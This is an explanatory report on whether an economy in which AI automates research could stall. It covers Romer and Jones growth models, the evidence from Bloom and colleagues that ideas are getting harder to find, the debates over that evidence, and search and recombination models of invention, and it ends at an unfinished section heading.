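# Could a self-improving AI economy stall? The limits of human and machine innovation

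## How do new ideas make an economy grow, and what would a stall be?

In a self-improving AI economy, artificial intelligence (AI) systems do much of the research that raises productivity, including the research that produces better AI systems. In some economic models, this research speeds up growth without limit. In others, it is held back because discoveries get harder to make, as they do for human researchers, or because machines do some parts of research badly. Most of these models grew out of a small set of equations that economists developed, largely from 1990 onwards, to explain why income per person in the United States has risen by about 2% a year for 150 years.

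### Why ideas differ from other inputs

Most inputs to production are rival, which means that one user shuts out the others. A lathe can't be in two workshops at once, and an engineer can attend to only one problem at a time. *Endogenous Technological Change* (Romer, 1990) built a theory of growth on the observation that ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of firms can use the same design, formula or piece of software at once. Skills are rival because they are tied to the person who has them. Teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first, whereas copying a finished design costs almost nothing compared with creating it.

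Doubling every input, including the work of designing the product, more than doubles output. Romer's example is a firm that makes hard disks. The firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time designing a 20-megabyte drive, builds a factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but it can reuse the design. If it had also doubled the design time to 20,000 hours, it could have designed a 30-megabyte drive, and the two factories together would ship three times the original amount of storage.

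The same holds for a whole country. A million workers need a million computers but only one spreadsheet program, so income per person depends on the total stock of ideas rather than on ideas per person. The Stanford economist Charles Jones derives the rest of the theory from this point in his survey *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021). People find ideas, and each idea can raise everyone's income.

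Economists cannot count ideas directly, so they usually track total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. If a country makes 1% more this year with the same workers and machines, its TFP has risen by 1%. But TFP also changes for reasons other than ideas. It fell for two decades in Italy and Spain, and since neither country had lost technical knowledge, Jones attributes the fall to misallocation, meaning that labour and capital were stuck in less productive uses.

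Jones estimates that TFP has contributed 1.3 percentage points of the 2% annual growth in US income per person since the 1950s. About 0.3 points came from better allocation, 0.7 from a rising share of people in research and 0.3 from population growth. He calls this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and he assumes one of its main parameters instead of estimating it. Neither the share of people in research nor the gains from better allocation can rise forever. Once both stop rising, TFP's contribution would fall to the 0.3 points from population growth.

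### The idea production function

The idea production function is the equation that gives the rate of new ideas from research effort and the ideas already found:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^φ

Here A is the level of technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the units. The two exponents are elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, so 1% more research effort yields λ% more new ideas at that moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow of new ideas if λ = 1, but multiplies it by only about 1.4 if λ = 0.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work.

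The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect present research. It is above 0 if they help and below 0 if they hinder. In Romer's account, an engineer today gets more done than an equally schooled engineer of a century ago because she can draw on everything that others found in between. She can learn even from patented inventions, since a patent on a widget stops rivals from selling it but not from studying it. Past discoveries may also make research harder. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, compares this case to fishing in a pond with only 100 fish, where each catch can make the next one harder.

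For living standards, however, the threshold that matters is 1. Growth is proportional, so the growth rate of technology, g, is dA/dt divided by A:

g = δ·R^λ·A^(φ−1)

With φ = 0.5, for instance, each researcher finds more new ideas every year, but that number grows more slowly than the stock of ideas, so the growth rate falls.

Romer set φ = 1. Technology then drops out of the right-hand side, and constant effort gives constant growth for ever. He acknowledged that unbounded growth in his model is "more like an assumption than a result". He left it as an empirical question whether research opportunities were petering out, but said recent history gave no evidence that they were. Setting φ = 1 also implies that more research effort makes growth permanently faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that the industrialised economies contradict this, because their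 research effort has multiplied while their growth has not.

Jones's remedy was a φ below 1. Technology then drags on its own growth rate, and only rising effort can offset the drag. If effort grows at rate n, it pushes the growth rate up by λn a year in proportional terms, while the advance of technology pulls it down by (1−φ)g. Growth holds steady when the two cancel:

g = λn/(1−φ)

Economists call this semi-endogenous growth, meaning growth that lasts only while research effort keeps growing. In this case, a research subsidy permanently raises the level of technology but only temporarily raises its growth rate. Because the share of people in research cannot exceed 100%, n must eventually fall to the rate of population growth. It has already fallen in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, where research employment grew by 4.1% a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.8% a year from 2003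 to 2018.

If φ is above 1, each advance makes the next so much easier that growth accelerates even with constant effort. Taken literally, the equation implies that technology becomes infinite at a finite date. The table shows how much the cases diverge when all have λ = 1, constant effort and initial growth of 2% a year.

| φ | Technology after 50 years (start = 1) | Growth rate then | Technology after 100 years | Growth rate then |
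|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1.59 | 0.5% | 1.91 | 0.3% |
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.0% | 3.00 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 2.0% | 7.39 | 2.0% |
| 1.5 | 4.00 | 4.0% | infinite | infinite |

The top row uses roughly the value of φ that Jones finds for the US economy as a whole. With φ = −2 and constant research effort, the cube of technology rises linearly, A³ = 1 + 0.06t, where t is the number of years and 0.06 is three times the initial growth rate of 2%. After 50 years, A³ is 4 and A is 1.59. The growth rate is then 2% divided by 4, or 0.5%. Technology takes 117 years to double and another 933 to double again, but it never stops rising. To keep growth at 2%, research effort would have to grow by 6% a year, or twentyfold over the 50 years.

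### Three meanings of "stall"

That example is a stall in one sense, because growth has slowed to a quarter of its old rate. This report calls that a slowdown, in which the growth rate falls while the level of technology keeps rising. How soon a slowdown becomes apparent depends heavily on φ. Jones considers an economy that grows at 2% but has a long-run rate of 1%. If φ = −2, its growth rate takes 14 years to fall halfway to the long-run rate. If φ = 0.8, his figure for computer chips, it takes 203 years, so growth could be slowing for generations before anyone was sure of it.

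A ceiling is a more severe outcome, in which growth approaches zero because technology is nearing a level it will never pass. In this model, technology has a ceiling if research effort shrinks steadily, but not if effort stays constant. Suppose effort falls by 1% a year forever, with φ = −2 and the other values as before. All future research then adds up to 100 years of work at today's rate, so technology levels off at 1.91 times its starting level, the 100-year value in the top row of the table. Even with φ = 1 there is a ceiling, at 7.39 times the starting level. Jones takes the possibility seriously because women in high-income countries have 1.7 children on average, fewer than the roughly two needed to keep a population from shrinking.

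Technology could also have a natural limit, if some best possible technology exists. Machines that did all the research would then reach that limit, and technology would stop improving. A stall in technology need not mean a stall in GDP. In Jones's version of this scenario, the machines keep building more machines, so the economy keeps expanding.

"Stall" can also mean a shortfall, where progress is slower than it would have been without AI. Identifying a shortfall requires comparing the paths with and without AI, not just looking at the growth rate. Suppose AI causes a one-off tenfold rise in research effort in the economy with φ = −2. Growth jumps from 2% to 20%, then declines, returning to 2% after 15 years. Someone who looked only at the growth rate over those years would see a severe slowdown. Yet technology would be at 2.15 times its starting level, compared with 1.24 times without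 the extra effort, and growth without it would have fallen to about 1%.

Conversely, growth might hold at a steady 1% for decades in an economy that would have grown at 1.5% had people kept doing the research themselves. Statisticians would see no break in the data, and they could not observe the faster growth that would have happened without AI.

### Two tasks and the slower one

Research involves different kinds of work, but the variable R treats it as one. Clancy's *What if we could automate invention?*, a plain-language guide to growth models with automated research, gives the example of robots that can analyse data without help while only people can collect it. If machines make analysis ten times as abundant and the supply of data stays the same, the increase in research depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input or task can replace another. Formally,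 σ is the percentage by which users change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%.

A standard formula makes the difference concrete. Let X₁ be the amount of analysis and X₂ the amount of data collection, give them equal weight, and start both at 1. When σ = 0.5, total research is

Y = 2/(1/X₁ + 1/X₂)

Ten times the analysis raises Y from 1 to 1.8, a hundred times raises it to 1.98, and even an infinite amount would raise it only to 2. With σ = 2, the corresponding formula gives 4.3 for ten times the analysis and 30 for a hundred times, with no upper limit. When σ is above 1, plenty of one task can make up for scarcity in the other, but when σ is below 1, every task is essential and the scarce one caps output.

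Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, extend the point to any number of tasks. With σ below 1, total output stays finite even with infinite amounts of every task but one. A weak link is an essential task that improves slowly and so limits total output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives an example from research, where computers invert matrices very quickly but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

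None of this shows that σ is below 1 in research. If scientists could make as many discoveries with far fewer experiments and far more analysis, machines that did only the analysis would be nearly as good as machines that did everything. Clancy doubts that this holds for a large share of innovation tasks, but he offers this as his view, not a measurement.

### What AI changes

In the semi-endogenous model, research effort ultimately grows only as fast as the population. AI could weaken that link by turning capital into research effort. The number of human inventors depends on births, as Clancy explains, and births no longer respond much to the size of the economy. But a larger economy can build more machine inventors. A trained AI model is close to a design in Romer's sense, since copying the file costs almost nothing. Running each copy still takes chips and electricity, which are rival goods,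 so the supply of machine researchers depends on investment.

Jones puts this into the idea production function by replacing R with a blend of capital and people, K^α·R^(1−α), where K is capital and α reflects the share of research tasks that capital performs. Better technology makes the economy larger, a larger economy accumulates more capital, and part of that capital goes back into research. With λ = 1, long-run growth becomes

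g = n/(1−φ−α)

For φ = −2 and a population that grows by 1% a year, this gives growth of 0.33% with no automation and 0.4% with half of research automated. Because n is still in the numerator, technology would stop growing in the long run if the population did. The formula also assumes σ = 1 between research tasks, which makes partial automation more effective than it would be if weak links held research back. Jones notes that US growth has not risen even though microscopes, computers and DNA sequencers have been automating parts of research for a century or more. This is a difficulty for the account, although growth might have fallen without these tools.

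With φ = −2, growth stops depending on population only when machines can replace people throughout the economy, in factories as well as in laboratories. Research effort then grows with investment in hardware rather than with n, and growth can speed up if the number of machine researchers rises faster than ideas become harder to find.

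## Has innovation been getting harder?

Economists can only infer how quickly ideas become harder to find. The best-known attempt is by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, who followed one ratio over several decades:

research productivity = growth rate of technology ÷ research effort

In Romer's model, the ratio of economic growth to research effort stays constant. In the United States, it has fallen by about 5% a year since the 1930s. Research effort is now 23 times what it was in 1930, but growth is no faster.

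Defenders of Romer's model could explain totals like these by the growing variety of products. If an economy makes more kinds of product every decade, total research effort might soar while effort per product stays flat. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked inside single industries, products and firms, where that explanation is much less plausible.

They measured research effort by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average wage of highly skilled workers. The result is an "effective number of researchers", which includes laboratory equipment as well as people. If spending doubles only because skilled wages have doubled, research effort has not changed.

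### Computer chips, step by step

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. *A dearth of ideas* (2020), a summary by the American Economic Association, puts this growth at a constant exponential rate of 35% a year, so the numerator of the ratio does not change. At that rate, chip density rises about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014.

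To measure research effort, Bloom and colleagues added up the R&D spending of dozens of semiconductor firms and converted it into effective researchers. Effort in 2014 was more than 18 times its 1971 level, but the number of transistors on a chip was still growing at the same 35% a year. Research productivity had therefore fallen by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

The same numbers give a value for φ. With λ = 1, research productivity equals δ·A^(φ−1), so it falls at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. For chips, research productivity fell 6.8% a year while technology grew 35% a year, so φ is about 0.8. For the whole economy, research productivity fell 5.1% a year while technology grew roughly 1.6% a year, so φ is about −2.

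Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, but only because chip density doubled so often. Each doubling of density lowered research productivity by about 13%, while each doubling of technology in the whole economy lowered it by nearly 90%.

### The other fields

Bloom and colleagues found falling research productivity in almost every field they examined.

| Field | Measure of progress | Period | Change in research productivity per year |
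|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | TFP growth | 1930–2015 | −5.1% |
| Computer chips | Growth in transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −6.8% |
| Corn | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −6.2% to −9.9% |
| Soybeans | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −4.4% to −7.3% |
| Wheat | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | −3.3% to −6.1% |
| Cotton | Growth in yield per acre | 1969–2009 | +1.3% to −3.4% |
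| New drugs | New molecules approved | 1970–2015 | −3.5% |
| Cancer | Years of life saved | 1975–2006 | −1.2% to −5.7% |
| Heart disease | Years of life saved | 1968–2011 | −3.7% to −7.2% |
| Publicly traded firms | Growth in sales, market value, staff or sales per worker | Three decades | −4.5% to −14.5% |

The ranges for crops come from two ways of counting research. The narrow count includes only research on better seed. That research grew between sixfold and 24-fold, depending on the crop, while yields kept rising by about 1.5% a year. The broad count adds research on crop protection, such as weedkillers. By that count, research productivity in cotton rose slightly, the only increase in the table. The ranges for the two diseases come from measuring research effort by either scientific publications or clinical trials.

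The firm figures show the steepest falls, but they are also the least direct measure of ideas, since a firm's sales can drop because a competitor did well. The decline seems to hold outside the United States too. The science blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund that applied the same method to firms in Germany and China and found the same decline.

An early version of the study, quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2018), concluded that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant rate.

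### Growth rates, deflators and head counts

Some of the objections concern the measurements. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on an early draft, questions the use of a constant percentage gain per researcher as the benchmark. Adding 1% to a large stock of technology is a bigger contribution than adding 1% to a small one.

For chips, the answer depends on which measure is used. In absolute terms, research became far more productive. Transistor density rose three-million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added well over 100,000 times as many transistors per chip as a researcher in 1971.

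The economy as a whole looks worse on either measure. If technology had grown by 2% a year for 85 years, a generous assumption, the absolute gain each year would now be 5.4 times as large. But research effort is 23 times as large, so the gain per researcher has still fallen by about three-quarters. For medicine, Bloom and colleagues counted drugs and years of life rather than growth rates, and both fell relative to effort. The objection therefore changes the meaning of the chip result but doesn't overturn the others.

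The choice of deflator does not explain the measured fall in research productivity. Suppose R&D spending grows by 6% a year, consumer prices by 3% and skilled wages by 4%. After 40 years, research effort has risen about 3.3-fold if spending is adjusted for prices, but only 2.2-fold if it is adjusted for wages. Bloom and colleagues adjusted for wages, which gives a smaller rise in effort and therefore a gentler fall in research productivity than adjusting for prices would.

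A harder problem is that researchers differ in talent. If a growing research sector draws in less talented researchers, output per researcher falls even if ideas are as easy to find as before. Ekerdt and Wu (2024) modeled this effect, and in their model the decline ends once the research sector stops expanding. Identical copies of an AI model would not dilute talent in this way, so to the extent that this effect explains the past decline, past trends are too pessimistic a guide to machine research.

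### One ratio, several possible causes

Even a perfectly measured ratio would not show why it fell. The blog essay *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas* accepts the data but questions the inference that ideas are getting harder to find. It gives the analogy of a driver who notices his car burning more fuel for the same acceleration, which could be because the engine has an inherent limit or because the car is climbing a hill.

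The essay's technical point is that three parameters can produce the same pattern. Two are λ and φ. The third, called θ here, is the elasticity of measured productivity with respect to the stock of ideas. Bloom and colleagues in effect set λ and θ to 1 and attribute the whole decline to φ. With all three free, steady growth in measured productivity is

θλn/(1−φ)

where n is again the growth rate of research effort. Suppose effort grows by 4% a year and productivity by 1%. Then φ = −3 fits, if λ and θ are both 1. But φ = 0 fits just as well if λ and θ are both 0.5. In that second economy past discoveries don't make new ones any harder. Researchers get in each other's way, and each idea adds less to output.

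This ambiguity does not matter for some forecasts. In both economies, permanently doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by 19%, because the long-run effect depends only on θλ/(1−φ). The cause does matter if it lies outside the formula, for instance if regulation or weak competition has been getting steadily worse. More research would not remove such a drag, and the drag would not prove that research had become less fruitful.

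### Counting ideas directly

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) examines where the link between research and growth weakens by testing separately whether research still produces ideas and whether ideas still produce growth. Using patents as a proxy for ideas, the researchers matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private-sector employers from 1977 to 2021, a far broader group than the publicly traded firms that many earlier studies used.

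Patents per dollar of R&D, with dollars adjusted for consumer price inflation, rose by about 50% over the period. But they fell among publicly traded firms, which may explain why earlier researchers saw a decline. When a firm spent 10% more on R&D, its patents rose by about 2.5% at the start of the period and about 4.6% at the end.

More patents could mean more trivial ones, so Fort and colleagues repeated the analysis with two measures of quality. They counted citations from other firms' patents, and they counted breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Both counts per R&D dollar were higher at the end of the period than at the start, although breakthroughs surged during the personal computer and internet boom and then fell back.

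Their results vary. They also tested whether firms were producing fewer patents than their research inputs would predict. In 15 of 18 versions of this test, the trend was flat, rising or mixed. But one of the two clear declines came from the most obvious comparison, patents granted against R&D spending, where patenting grew much more slowly than spending alone would have implied.

Much of the apparent contradiction with Bloom and colleagues comes from different definitions of productivity. Patents per dollar measure new ideas per unit of effort, (dA/dt)/R. Research productivity, as defined here, divides that by the existing stock of ideas, A. If φ is between 0 and 1, patents per dollar rise while research productivity falls, and both teams are right. Fort and colleagues report that the national stock of patents has been growing faster over time. But real R&D spending roughly tripled, so research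 productivity still declined unless the growth rate of the patent stock also tripled.

The rise in patents per dollar is harder to reconcile with the φ of −2 for the whole economy, which implies that each researcher finds fewer new ideas every year. Both could be true if a patent today raises productivity by a smaller percentage than a patent did in 1977.

In the second half of the study, a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster in 1977–1982 had sales per worker that grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–2017 the difference was 3.7 points. Ideas were still linked to growth at the firms that produced them. But the growth common to all patenting firms, after allowing for their patents, size and age, declined from the early 1990s.

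That remainder is the weak point in the argument that ideas are not to blame. It contains everything that affects all firms alike, including regulation, demand and the benefit firms get from each other's discoveries. Fort and colleagues suggest that this benefit may have shrunk. If it has, new ideas are contributing less to the economy even though their owners gain more from them. The regressions also show only correlation, and a popular product might lead a firm both to patent more and to sell more. Patents also don't cover inventions that firms keep secret.

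### Are discoveries becoming less disruptive?

A separate line of evidence concerns the kind of ideas that researchers produce. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents with a measure called the CD index. The index looks at later work that cites a paper. If the later work ignores the paper's own references, the paper has apparently displaced what came before, and if the later work cites those references too, the paper has built on them. In symbols,

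CD = (a − b)/(a + b + c)

where a is the number of later works that cite only the paper, b the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c the number that cite only the references. The index runs from −1 to 1. Its average fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by roughly 80 to 90% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

If a database has lost a paper's reference list, the formula gives that paper an index of exactly 1, the highest possible score, because nobody can appear to cite its references and b and c are both zero. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) reports many entries with missing references in the data, although most of the original documents had references. A plotting error had hidden these entries from the published graphs. They were more common among older works, and Holst and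 colleagues attribute the reported decline to their falling share.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied that a statistically significant decline remains after removing these entries. The size of the decline is still disputed, and the original figure of 90% is unreliable. Even an undisputed decline would be weak evidence about research productivity, because a paper that extends earlier work can be worth more than one that displaces it. The progress described by Moore's law, for example, came largely from successive refinements of the same technology.

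### Is the problem in the market?

If research is still producing good ideas, something else must be slowing growth. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, which relies on the 2025 draft of the study by Fort and colleagues, attributes the slowdown to markets. If plant breeders kept producing better seed but farmers didn't buy it, for example, crop yields would stagnate and Bloom's method would show a fall in research productivity.

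The essay's main explanation is a decline in allocative efficiency, the tendency of the most productive firms to win the most business. An economy's productivity is an average of its firms' productivity, weighted by market share. If one firm produces 100 units per worker and another produces 200, and they split the market equally, the average is 150. If the more productive firm's share drops to 40%, the average drops to 140, even though neither firm has become less productive. The essay cites Decker and colleagues (2017), who found that productivity growth within US firms had held up while less productive firms gained market share. It also cites Akcigit and Ates (2020), who attribute the decline in business dynamism mostly to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders.

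This account fits the weak growth of recent decades better than it fits all of Bloom's evidence. Chip makers adopted each new generation of chips on schedule for over 40 years and buyers took them up eagerly, yet research effort still had to rise 18-fold. The 2026 version of the study by Fort and colleagues also weakens the essay's claim that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms, because it finds that the link between a firm's patents and its growth has strengthened. The essay reports three times as many breakthrough patents per R&D dollar as in 1977, but the 2026 version describes a surge followed by a partial decline.

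The Economic Innovation Group (EIG) is a US research organisation where Goldschlag, one of the study's authors, works. Its *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* suggests several possible causes of the common drag, including slower diffusion of ideas between firms, fewer start-ups as the labour force grows more slowly, and established firms that use political connections to keep rivals out. It adds that federal regulation alone does not explain the loss of dynamism. It does not estimate how much any of these causes has reduced growth.

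Competition between firms is another possible explanation. *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), a Marginal Revolution blog post, reproduces the abstract of a study of US manufacturing from 1976 to 2018. The study found that the returns to a firm's R&D had risen sharply, but that the results also went out of date faster as rivals overtook them. Firms therefore have good reason to spend more on research, but much of the extra spending only replaces what competitors have made obsolete.

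### If research effort became abundant

These accounts differ most in what they imply if AI suddenly made research effort plentiful. If ideas are the constraint, the earlier example of a tenfold rise in effort with φ = −2 applies, and technology eventually settles at about 2.15 times the level it would otherwise have reached. That gain would roughly double living standards, although the next doubling would take another eightfold rise in effort.

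If adoption is the constraint, the gain may be small. If invention and adoption combine like analysis and data collection in the earlier example with σ = 0.5, ten times as many inventions would less than double the flow of improvements that reach users. The remaining inventions would go unused until firms, customers or regulators are ready for them.

EIG leans towards this second prediction and warns that a flood of AI-generated ideas "might not automatically translate into a productivity boom". The results of Fort and colleagues only partly support it. If patents still raise a firm's growth as much as ever, and something unrelated is slowing all firms, more ideas should still raise growth. The gain would be small only if something else were also true, such as firms growing mainly at each other's expense. In that case, a tenfold rise in research across all firms would make products obsolete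 sooner and add much less to total output than you would expect from any one firm's experience.

Slow adoption also constrains AI research less than most other research. A developer that finds a better way to train models can use it in its next model without persuading farmers, hospitals or competitors to change anything. Slow adoption could therefore limit AI's effect on the wider economy while leaving its effect on AI development largely intact.

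The first years of abundant research would help distinguish these accounts. If ideas are the constraint, discoveries and TFP growth should both jump, then fade as the easier discoveries run out. If adoption is the constraint, patents and drug candidates should multiply while TFP growth barely changes.

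## Why would ideas become harder to find, and would machines face the same limits?

The φ of −2 for the US economy describes research that people did. It would apply to machines only if ideas became harder to find because of what is left to discover. If the cause is how people learn, a machine researcher could have quite a different φ. Economists have proposed explanations of both kinds.

### The easiest ideas go first

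Researchers usually start with the problems they expect to solve most easily, so the remaining ones are harder on average. The search for chemical elements followed this pattern. In 1807 and 1808 the English chemist Humphry Davy isolated six metals, including sodium and calcium, by running current from a battery through their compounds. Two centuries later, Russian and American physicists needed a nuclear reactor, a particle accelerator and many months of work to make six atoms of element 117.

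Economists call the depletion of undiscovered ideas "fishing out", after a pond with a limited stock of fish. Most of the evidence for it is indirect. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity fell within single fields such as chips and corn. Fishing out would cause such a decline, but other things could too.

Fishing out would affect machines as well as people, and machines that did a century's research in ten years would use up the easy problems ten times as fast. But what counts as easy depends on the researcher. People avoid problems that need a million tedious calculations or a close reading of 100,000 papers, and some of those may be easy for a machine. AI could add a second stock of easy problems. In the idea production function, this would raise the constant δ without changing φ. The rate of discovery would rise sharply, then fall as the machines used up the new stock.

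### The burden of knowledge

Ideas may become harder to find because researchers have more to learn before they can contribute new ones. In *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2008) writes that anyone who wants to stand on the shoulders of giants must first climb up their backs, and the climb gets longer as knowledge accumulates. Researchers can study for longer, which leaves fewer years for research, or learn a narrower specialism and rely on colleagues for the rest. For example, Ted Hoff had the idea for the microprocessor and worked on it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

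Jones tested the idea using US patents from 1975 to 1999 and the birth dates of about 55,000 inventors. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Solo inventors became less likely to switch fields between patents, which Jones interprets as a 6% rise in specialisation per decade.

Jones also compared fields, measuring how much there was to know in each by the number of earlier patents that a new one built on. Fields with more to know had larger teams and more specialised inventors. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Yet inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29. Jones argues that people choose their field partly by how long it takes to train. Few would enter a field that demanded many more years of study for the same income, so people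 in fields with more to learn specialise more narrowly.

Teams might also grow because communication has become easier. Jones replies that it is hard to explain why inventors train longer and also specialize more narrowly unless there is more to learn, since longer study of the same body of knowledge should broaden their expertise. His sample of ages included only inventors whose birth dates he could find in public records, so it was not random.

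These trends look too small to explain most of the fall in research productivity. If a patent needed 35% more inventors in 1999 than in 1975 and nothing else changed, output per inventor fell by about 1.2% a year. Inventors also started their careers later, which reduces output by perhaps another 0.2% a year, assuming a 35-year career. Research productivity in the whole economy fell by about 5% a year, so the burden of knowledge would account for roughly a quarter of the decline. The share could be larger if narrower expertise also made each idea less valuable.

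Some new ideas reduce how much researchers must learn. *Against the Burden of Knowledge*, an online essay, points out that astronomers who replaced Copernicus's circular orbits with ellipses did not need to master Ptolemy's older system. Jones accepts that a scientific revolution could simplify the knowledge researchers need, but in the technologies he studied, such simplifications did not stop teams from growing.

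He also suggests that faster teaching could offset the burden, but thinks human physiology probably limits how fast people can learn. Machines avoid much of this limit. If 1,000 researchers each need another five years of training, they spend 5,000 years in total. An AI model needs to learn the same material only once, and its developer can then copy it any number of times. One copy could also combine Hoff's expertise with Faggin's, so it would have less need for a team. Developers would still have to pay for the original training and update the model as knowledge advanced, and a model can't learn laboratory skills that nobody has recorded.

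If the burden caused a quarter of the decline, and copying removed the burden entirely, φ would rise from about −2 to about −1.3. Research would become easier to sustain, but φ would still be far below the threshold of 1.

### Research as a search

From the 1950s to the 1990s, US research employment rose sixfold while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. To explain this, *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) models research as a series of random draws. Each draw produces a technique of some quality, which counts as a breakthrough only if it is better than the best technique so far.

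After K draws, the chance that the next one will be the best yet is 1/K on average. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2022) compares this to weather records. If the climate is stable, each of K days is equally likely to be the hottest. Breakthroughs therefore become rarer as research accumulates, and each doubling of the total number of draws produces about 0.7 breakthroughs on average. Research effort has to keep growing to keep the number of patents steady for this reason.

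The size of each breakthrough depends on the upper tail of the distribution, or how common exceptionally good ideas are. The table gives the expected quality of the best draw from each of four distributions.

| Quality of a single draw | Best of 10 | Best of 100 | Best of 1,000 | Best of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| Bell curve, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
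| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| Heavy-tailed (Pareto, β = 2) | 5.7 | 17.7 | 56 | 1,772 |

For N draws, the expected value of the best draw is N/(N+1) in the top row and 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N for the exponential distribution. Every tenfold increase in draws adds about 2.3 to the exponential value. In the bottom row, where the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x², every tenfold increase multiplies the best draw by about 3.2.

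Suppose a field has tried 1,000 ideas, and AI makes it possible to try a million. If quality is evenly spread up to a cap, the best technique improves by 0.1%. With a bell curve it improves by 50%, with an exponential distribution it nearly doubles, and with the heavy tail it becomes 32 times as good. Whether machine search stalls depends on which of these distributions best describes the quality of real ideas.

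The heavy-tailed case leads back to the idea production function. If the chance of exceeding x is x^(−β), the best draw grows as

A = K^(1/β)

Each unit of research effort is one draw, so K rises at rate R. Differentiating and substituting K = A^β gives

dA/dt = (1/β)·R·A^(1−β)

This is the idea production function with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − β. The US value of φ = −2 corresponds to β = 3, so doubling technology takes eight times as many draws. With an exponential distribution, φ keeps falling as technology improves. The growth rate of technology then falls towards zero, even if research accumulates at a constant percentage rate. Kortum therefore needed a heavy-tailed distribution to reproduce steady growth.

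Charles Jones suggests telling heavy tails from thin ones by counting breakthroughs. If the tail is heavy, breakthroughs are large enough that a constant number each year can sustain growth, but if it is thin, each one is a small improvement and their number must keep rising. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, found little trend in US inventors' patent applications since the 1920s. With later data, Jones finds large increases in patents, breakthrough patents and academic papers, which he takes as support for thin tails. This evidence is suggestive at best, because changes in patent law and pressure to publish can also raise these counts.

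Machines could also change the distribution from which ideas are drawn. Kortum kept it fixed for simplicity, but noted that successful research could create general knowledge that improves later draws. An AI system that proposed better candidates would have the same effect. A single improvement gives a one-off gain, so the distribution would have to keep improving to sustain growth.

### Too many combinations to test

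Inventors don't have to draw ideas from a fixed list, because each new idea can become an ingredient of others. Edison tried thousands of materials in his light bulb before he found a good filament, and the finished bulb then made desk lamps and headlights possible. According to research that Charles Jones cites, half of US patents in the 1800s combined existing technologies in new ways, and in recent decades more than three-quarters have.

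In Martin Weitzman's *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, an essay on long-run growth, illustrates this with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 possible pairs. If 1% of pairs work, testing them all yields 49 new ideas, which form new pairs with each other and with the old ones. Growth is slow at first, but the sixth round has 1.6 million untested pairs and the seventh has 153 million. At $1 million per test, the entire US GDP of 2020 would pay for only 21 million tests.

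Machines could lower the cost of a test. If it fell a thousandfold, to $1,000, the same money would buy 21 billion tests, more than enough to complete one more round, the seventh. But by the same arithmetic, the eighth round has about 1.2 trillion untested pairs, and the money would cover less than 2% of them.

Growth could still be much faster than before. Once money is the limit, cheaper tests let the income from each idea pay for more tests, which produces more successes. The faster growth lasts only while 1% of new pairs of ideas keep working. In Weitzman's model, growth can stop if ideas become harder to combine, or become infinite if they become easier to combine.

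Charles Jones adds to this picture that recipes differ in quality. If a recipe can include or leave out each of N ingredients, there are 2^N possible recipes, so every new ingredient doubles the number. If recipe quality has an exponential tail, the quality of the best recipe rises in proportion to the logarithm of the number of recipes, and so to N. Technology therefore grows by 2% a year if researchers add 2% more ingredients each year, because the number of recipes grows fast enough to offset the rarity of very good ones.

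But someone has to find the best recipe. With 50 ingredients there are about a million billion recipes, and a 51st ingredient doubles that number. If assessing each recipe took resources, research budgets could not keep up and growth would slow. Jones's result depends on researchers dismissing almost all bad combinations without using resources. The essay compares this with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's account of his own work, in which useless combinations never came to mind.

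### Machines that choose what to test

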